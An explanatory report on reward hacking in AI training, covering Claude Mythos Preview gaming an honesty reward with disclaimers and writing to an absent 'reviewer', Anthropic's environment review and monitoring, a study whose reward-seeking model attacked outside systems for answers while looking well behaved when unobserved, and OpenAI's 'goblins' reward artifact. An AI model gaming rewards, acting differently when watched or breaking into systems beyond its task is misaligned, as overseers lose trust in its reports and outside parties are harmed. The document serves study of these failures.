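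In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding large numbers of disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments before continuing. A bookmaker can't undo the exploitation of a bonus in this way, because its customers keep the money and remember the method.

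By that spring, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. Its automatic review flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the system, asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it, and required repaired environments to pass a new review before it used them again. During this period it flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors.

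Some flawed environments still got through, in some cases because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic has been tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings. It has also added automatic monitoring to its riskier environments, and designed the monitoring to avoid rewarding models for evading it. In a later assessment of the security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

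To estimate what all this checking prevents, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model then attacked computer systems outside the test to obtain the answers, even after it had described those systems as real. It had never done so before this training. The model appeared well behaved when a test had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misconduct, so an ordinary check could easily have missed the problem.

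The researchers conclude that reward hacking plausibly contributed to the recent incidents. A stronger comparison would include a second copy of the model, trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. Anthropic's released models are a rough substitute, and none of those it tested misbehaved to the same degree.

A flawed reward can also affect later models even after a company fixes it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to favour answers about mischievous creatures. Models trained on that reward learned to mention such creatures. OpenAI then used some of these models' answers to train new models,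 and correcting the original reward would not have removed the goblins from those answers.
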